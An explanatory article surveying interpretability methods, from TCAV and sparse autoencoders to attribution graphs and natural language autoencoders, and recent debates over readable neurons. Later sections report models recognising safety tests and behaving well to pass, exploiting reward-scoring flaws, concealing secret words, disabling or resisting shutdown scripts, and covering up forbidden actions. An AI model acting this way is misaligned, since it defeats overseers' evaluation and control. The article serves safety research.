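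A single generated image can also mislead. For one neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network for classifying photographs, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head with both eyes. When the program generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which showed that the neuron mostly detects fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

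### Naming neurons automatically

A person still has to decide what such an image shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a collection of photographs in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. The program runs the network on all the photographs and finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
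2. It stretches the neuron's feature map to the size of each photograph and marks the region M above that level.
3. It compares M with the region L that people labelled with a concept, using the *intersection over union*:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

with both counts summed over the photographs. If the marked regions cover 200 pixels, lamps cover 300 and the two share 100, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. That is a lenient limit, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area.

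Human raters checked the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The program's acceptance rate was lower in the first layer (37%, compared with 82% for people), partly because the collection had too few labels for simple patterns.

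Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. They replaced the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single neurons in AlexNet are therefore much better units to study than random mixtures.

### Testing for a concept

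A neuron's label shows what it responds to, but not whether the network's output depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test for concepts that users choose themselves. They called it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", it works like this:

1. The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
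2. The program records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph x, it computes how fast the zebra score h would rise if the activations a(x) moved in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

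If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 photographs, the concept's score is 0.9. Unlike a heat map, this is a global explanation, but it ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that barely raises the network's zebra output for every zebra photograph still scores 1.

Even a random set of photographs produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, stripes mattered for recognizing zebras and red for recognizing fire engines, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to recognizing aprons.

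To test TCAV against a known answer, researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks still recognised the objects. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people used heat maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

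TCAV was also useful on a medical network that grades eye disease in diabetics. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm typical of the more severe grade. However, a user has to think of the right concept first, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) shows that someone can reverse the result by making small changes to the example photographs.

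### Circuits and neurons with several meanings

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the weights between neurons in InceptionV1. They use the term *circuit* for a group of internal features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom.

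The best-studied circuit detects curves. A family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds most strongly to a different angle. The weights that feed them from simpler curve detectors are arranged in a curve, so each neuron responds to short pieces of curve along the path of the curve it detects. The researchers tested this account with optimized images, photographs and drawn curves. Few explanations of a network are precise enough to rebuild part of it, but this one was, which allowed a stricter test. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial neurons with weights set by hand according to the account, and they responded to curves much as the learned neurons did.

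Other neurons are harder to explain. One responds to cat faces and cat legs, but also to the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues suggest that networks do this to represent more internal features than they have neurons, which they call *superposition*. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent dogs, cars and boats. The network can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

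- dog = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read each object by taking the dot product of the activations with the object's direction and applying a ReLU. For a photograph of a car, the readings are 0 for dog, 1 for car and 0 for boat. If a dog and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the dog and car readings are both 0.5. The scheme works well as long as the objects rarely occur together, but neither neuron has a single meaning. Researchers still dispute how much superposition explains, though the hypothesis has shaped most later work on language models.

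### Probes and patching in language models

The simplest tool for language models is the *linear probe*, usually a logistic regression with one layer's activations as its inputs. A researcher looking for grammatical tense records activations for sentences in the past and present and trains the probe to separate them. TCAV finds its concept vectors in the same way. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned the property from its own training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe of the same kind on random labels for words, and distrusting the first if the second does nearly as well.

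*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information:

1. A program runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations.
2. It runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
3. It measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Let d be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

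(d after patching − d for the Colosseum) / (d for the Eiffel Tower − d for the Colosseum)

If d is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching, then patching recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, an effect of 75%. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related method on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They disturbed the subject's embeddings and then restored one activation at a time. Restoring an activation had the largest effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and in later layers at the end of the prompt.

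Patching avoids some of the problems with blacking out parts of an image or deleting words, because the replacement activations come from a real input. Mixing activations from two runs can still produce a combination unlike any that occurs in normal use. An activation may also seem unimportant only because another can perform the same function, just as covering part of a photograph may have little effect if the same evidence appears elsewhere in it.

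### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of internal features, usually far more than the layer has neurons. Its *encoder* turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f, and its *decoder* rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one internal feature. Training minimizes

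‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. In the two-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would have three internal features and describe the car's activations (−0.5, 0.87) as "car 1, dog 0, boat 0".

The penalty also makes the autoencoder's feature values too small. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have the value 1, training chooses the value f that minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, which is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature gets the value 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

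In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The following year, they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

The autoencoder identifies these features only by number. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. To test the label, they can give only the label to another language model, have that model predict the feature's activation on new passages, and compare the predictions with the actual values. A label based only on the strongest examples may miss what weaker activations mean.

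Researchers can test how a feature affects the output by changing its activation. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Sparse autoencoders have since performed worse than hoped in some practical uses, but similar networks provide the features researchers use to trace a model's computation from input to output.

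### From Dallas to Austin

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), another paper from Anthropic, replaces the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has only a few features active at a time. It uses the input to each MLP to help predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

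*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published alongside it, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin":

1. A program runs the prompt and records the active features. It holds the attention weights and normalization fixed, as one version of relevance propagation does, so that the direct effects between features become linear.
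2. It calculates the direct effect of each feature s on each later feature t as aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection for this prompt. The results form an *attribution graph* that leads from the input tokens to the possible outputs. Separate error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
3. The program removes weak connections, and the researchers group features with similar meanings.
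4. In the resulting graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The word "capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals. Together these activate features that favour "Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes.
5. To test the graph, the researchers return to the original model and replace the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The answer changes to "Sacramento".

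The last step matters most because the graph describes a substitute for the model. The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that Claude represents the state as a separate step, although its output never mentions Texas.

A substitute can produce the right outputs through different steps from those of the original model. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings are known. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder may show A leading directly to both B and C. Training the transcoder to use few features encourages this error. In the Dallas example, it would overstate the importance of the direct route to "Austin". The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another, because the program holds the attention weights fixed.

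Other groups have since adapted the method to open models. Neuronpedia lists programs for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B, all far smaller than current commercial models.

### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs take trained people a long time to interpret. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, produce text instead. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Training works as follows:

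1. The researchers record activations from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale each to length 1.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the corresponding texts and guesses which aspects a language model would use to predict the next word. Both copies first train on pairs of activations and guesses, since without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense.
3. The verbalizer then receives new activations, each in place of a token's embedding, and writes several descriptions z of each.
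4. The reconstructor reads only a description and outputs an activation ĥ(z).
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

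If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, because rebuilding worked almost as well after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

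They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and usually rhymed it with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the model's activation:

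h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the change succeeded only about half the time and some lines came out garbled.

### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

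In another case, a user asked Claude to solve a sum with a programming tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had computed 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than one for numbers ending in 92.

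NLAs can also show signs that a model recognises it is being tested. When Claude had a chance to blackmail an engineer in a simulation, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude wrote nothing like this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a run if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed a sign, so these figures are useful for comparisons but aren't the model's estimate of the probability that it was being tested. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the figures stayed the same or fell, as expected if the measure works.

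In the hardest test, an auditing game, the researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still fails too often to show that a model has no hidden motive.

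Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower task in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, then had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

### Descriptions that rebuild well but are false

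The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

NLAs do worse on smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell". Even so, a language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates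 about 97% to 99% of the time.

Training on the rebuilding error doesn't reliably fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as rebuilding improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training goal itself is the problem, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

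*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose training started from deliberately false guesses written by Claude. After training, 99.3% of the NLA's claims were still implausible, yet its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. The experiment used a small model, and the false guesses usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. But the result shows that a high FVE is no evidence that the rest of a description is true.

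These error rates concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. The error rate for claims about what the model internally represents is unknown because they can't be checked in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes instead of details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming them with other methods. The cases of the Russian answers and the rigged tool are convincing because the training data and the attribution graph provided separate evidence.

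Changes to training may make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims during the last 50 rounds, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. Without that copy, an informative description may not improve the reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to "left or right" is informative, but those two directions still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. The same description does help the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy. This method kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting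 the growth in false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model identified an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, so the descriptions revealed something it could not otherwise report. The descriptions were less helpful in explaining the model's behaviour. When it gave a wrong answer suggested by a misleading hint, neither longer training nor the improved methods made the descriptions better at showing whether the hint was the cause.

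### Places in a picture and positions in a text

These methods differ most between images and text in how researchers learn what an internal feature means. In an image model, a program can gradually adjust pixels until a neuron responds, producing a picture. The same procedure on a text model produces embeddings that correspond to no token, so researchers describe a language feature from the passages that activate it. These passages show what tends to accompany the feature, which may not be what triggers it. If a feature responds to contracts, for example, the trigger could be the legal content or just the long sentences. An optimized picture contains only what raised the activation, though it may not resemble anything in the real world.

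The position of an active feature also means different things in image and text models. In a convolutional network, a wheel detector is active roughly where the wheel is. In a language model, each token's activations can draw on all the tokens before it, so a feature may be active far from its evidence. "Rabbit" appeared at a line break, and 491 was available before the tool returned anything. An explanation of a text model therefore has to follow information from token to token as well as from layer to layer.

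Vision transformers also move information between patches, and researchers have begun to study the consequences with sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The network used boundary features to outline objects and features for several kinds of depth cue to estimate distance. For classification, it used some features that were active everywhere *except* on the object. A heat map of such a feature for a photograph of a rabbit would highlight the grass, although the feature helps to identify the rabbit.

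Training data also affects which features a network learns. In early 2025, Samuel Stevens and colleagues compared DINOv2 with CLIP, which learned from images with captions. They found features for cultural ideas in CLIP, such as one for scenes and symbols of Brazil, but found no equivalent in DINOv2. Mateusz Pach and colleagues found that the features of a sparse autoencoder for CLIP responded to more uniform sets of images than CLIP's own neurons did. Changing one of these features could also change what a language model connected to CLIP wrote about a picture.

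## How much of a large network these methods explain

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and an attribution graph to show that a model works out that Dallas is in Texas before naming Austin as the state capital. It is hard to say how much of a network such findings cover, because each method misses something different and researchers have no common unit for measuring what the methods miss.

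### Ten scores for a ten-token prompt

Input attributions show which inputs mattered but not what the model computed from them. A model could complete the sentence about Dallas by working out the state first, or it could have memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair. "Dallas" and "capital" would probably get most of the credit in both cases, so the scores wouldn't show which method the model used.

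One measure of how much happens between a language model's input and output is the number of neurons it has to keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost the same. A neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP, and it has an activation for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 286,000 neurons per token. A ten-token prompt would then involve nearly three million neuron activations, which an attribution reduces to ten numbers.

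### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's intermediate activations, but it rebuilds them imperfectly. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by replacing one layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

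The scores researchers usually reported made the damage look much smaller. Suppose a model has a loss (its average prediction error) of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder and to 12 with the layer's activations set to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" 98% of the loss, because it avoids 9.8 of the 10 points added by zeroing the layer, even though it raises the model's loss by 10%.

(12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98%

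of the loss. But if it takes ten times as much computing power to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the missing 2% is worth nine tenths of the model's training. Converting loss into computing power is only approximate, since it is difficult to find the right curve for a given model, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq.

Autoencoders have improved since 2024, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) still reports a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so at least part of the error is information that the model represents and the autoencoder misses.

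DeepMind's team tested whether an autoencoder with a large error could still be useful. Contrary to their expectation, a classifier built from a few of its features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at making a model forget a subject. The one partial exception was a study in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

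In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about these results, Nanda said that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. These tools included linear probes and *steering vectors*, which are directions that a program adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simpler tools' advantage is unsurprising, because only the probe learns from labelled examples of the concept.

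### A quarter of the prompts

Attribution graphs trace a model's computation from input to output, but they often fail to explain it clearly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples, such as Dallas and Austin, come from that quarter. Even these graphs omit part of the mechanism, because they treat attention weights as fixed and leave error nodes unexplained.

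A person also needed a few hours to work out each graph, even though the prompts were only tens of words long. AI agents can now do some of this work, but a long conversation requires much more of it. At 286,000 neurons per token, a text of 1,000 tokens involves 286 million activations, and the number of possible connections grows even faster than the number of activations.

Two other problems get worse with the newest systems. An AI agent takes many turns, uses tools and picks its words partly at random, so one graph for one token explains very little of what it did. Also, when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which can make that part look less important than it was. Nanda and colleagues cite both problems as reasons a nearly complete explanation still seems far off.

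Researchers seldom have a correct answer to compare an explanation with, and readable features alone are weak evidence. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, some common summary scores did not reliably distinguish these autoencoders from ones for trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in heat maps that barely changed when they scrambled an image classifier.

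### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to untangle superposition, the supposed sharing of neurons by unrelated internal features. Nick Cammarata helped develop this idea as a co-author of *Zoom In*, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. If he is right, researchers can study the neurons directly and avoid the autoencoder's error.

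Cammarata's evidence from image models starts with InceptionV1, whose dog neurons also carry information about cars. He and Chris Olah had taken this for superposition. If the network were storing the car there, later neurons should recover it, but Cammarata now reports that none of them uses that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

The neuron that responded to both cats and cars also has a new explanation. It apparently detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article about the essay.

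Retraining provides stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that a fault in the old design had made them hard to interpret.

He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If unrelated things shared neurons because the network had too little capacity, the small networks should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples because the two hypotheses predict different results. But it covers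 only one family of image classifiers, and a person or program still has to decide whether a neuron represents one broad concept or a mixture of unrelated things.

### Neurons in language models

For text, Cammarata relies on audits of much newer models. In 2023, a rater in an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

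Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, are very different. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, calling each a *pole*, because the two sides can respond to different things. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

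Cammarata thinks that many of the neurons that seem to do several things started with one function and expanded from it, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed two unrelated patterns.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as offshoots but a stricter rater could count as separate jobs. Some apparent extra jobs came from faults in the tools. For example, the *Titanic* neuron also became active when the next word was going to be "boat", which the program missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata advises against treating the percentage as precise.

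The comparison with 2023 is also only a rough one, because the models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron have all changed. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and about 3.3 million poles, two per neuron, so even a remainder of 2% to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, reports two further observations from Cammarata's later arguments. Layers that Cammarata forced to work with very few neurons seemed to stay readable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that already existed. If the second observation holds generally, the autoencoders have added error and little else.

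In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked single neurons from open models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. That is a good result for units that need no extra training, but it is stronger evidence that neurons are useful than that nearly all of them have one job.

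### How many neurons it takes

A network of readable neurons can still be too large to understand if every prediction needs a great many of them. Goodfire's companion paper, released by Curt Tigges and co-authors in November 2026, examined this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. According to inneratom-ai, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

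However, they left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%. The 2.9% rise in loss is also not negligible. In the invented example above, a rise of 0.2 was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the computing power. A 2.9% rise would take the loss in that example from 2.0 to 2.058, which is equivalent to losing about half.

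The group used the same limit of 2.9% for 23 open models. These are the results for the smallest and largest ordinary models in each family:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
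| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number someone would have to read still rose about twentyfold.

This undermines the hope that reading neurons will make whole predictions easy to follow. It is still compatible with Cammarata's main claim, because 286,000 neurons could each have a clear function. The group also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. It hasn't yet checked this in the model Goodfire used or tested the 90% figure.

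### What the critics object to

The essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that people can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook much.

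Potts's first objection is a fair criticism of the language-model figures, which are preliminary, but a less fair one of the retrained image networks, since anyone can repeat that experiment. His second objection is harder to answer. Knowing that one neuron detects the *Titanic* and another predicts "boat" doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because Hilton's figure is the share of the computation that researchers understand, while Cammarata's is the share of its parts whose main function a person can name. The gap also exists in tiny networks. AlgZoo, a collection released in January 2026, consists of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

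Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, he acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He and his colleagues planned to publish more technical results on modern language models. The essay calls the idea a working hypothesis, which seems about right, because the case is fairly strong for the image network he studied but still unproven for language models.

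### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had given up on explaining networks completely. They would instead work on specific safety problems and judge their methods by whether they helped. They were disappointed with what attempts at complete explanation had achieved, both in their own work and in other people's. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly.

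Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of certain safety tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this steering vector from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better than this subtraction.

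The result requires some caution, because the vector might have contained something that caused misbehaviour as well as something about tests. Nanda and colleagues consider this unlikely.

In another case, DeepMind's researchers found a likely explanation for a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning, because methods that use activations took a lot of resources to run on such a large model. The model seemed confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers added that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown in a later test with the same clarification, so confusion may not explain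 every such case.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Its team had long aimed to understand networks fully by describing their parts and how these interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company had urgent cases to investigate. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Finding out why a model did this often requires knowing what was happening inside it at the time, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of that.

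Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This judgement is consistent with the error rates of natural language autoencoders.

The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, needed repairs within months. It lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, using the effect of small changes in the activations, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average. Their new version sorts the activations into groups, mostly ignores the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

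### The case for continuing the fuller programme

Tools that explain only part of a model can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main reasons for their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Most successes so far have been in explaining the clear structure. Every current tool could easily miss a dangerous behaviour that depends on the rules of thumb.

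A fuller account of how a network works might help developers find rare failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to use the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in ten million uses. A test with a million random inputs would have about a 90% chance of finding no failure. An estimate based on the network's structure could in principle detect the risk anyway, and developers could then train the model to reduce it. This is still a hope, and ARC is working on the mathematical problems it raises.

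Researchers also disagree about how science advances. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, so a field that funds only work with a clear use may miss its most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Members of DeepMind's team disagree about how much open-ended research to do, but the team thinks the field already has plenty because researchers enjoy it.

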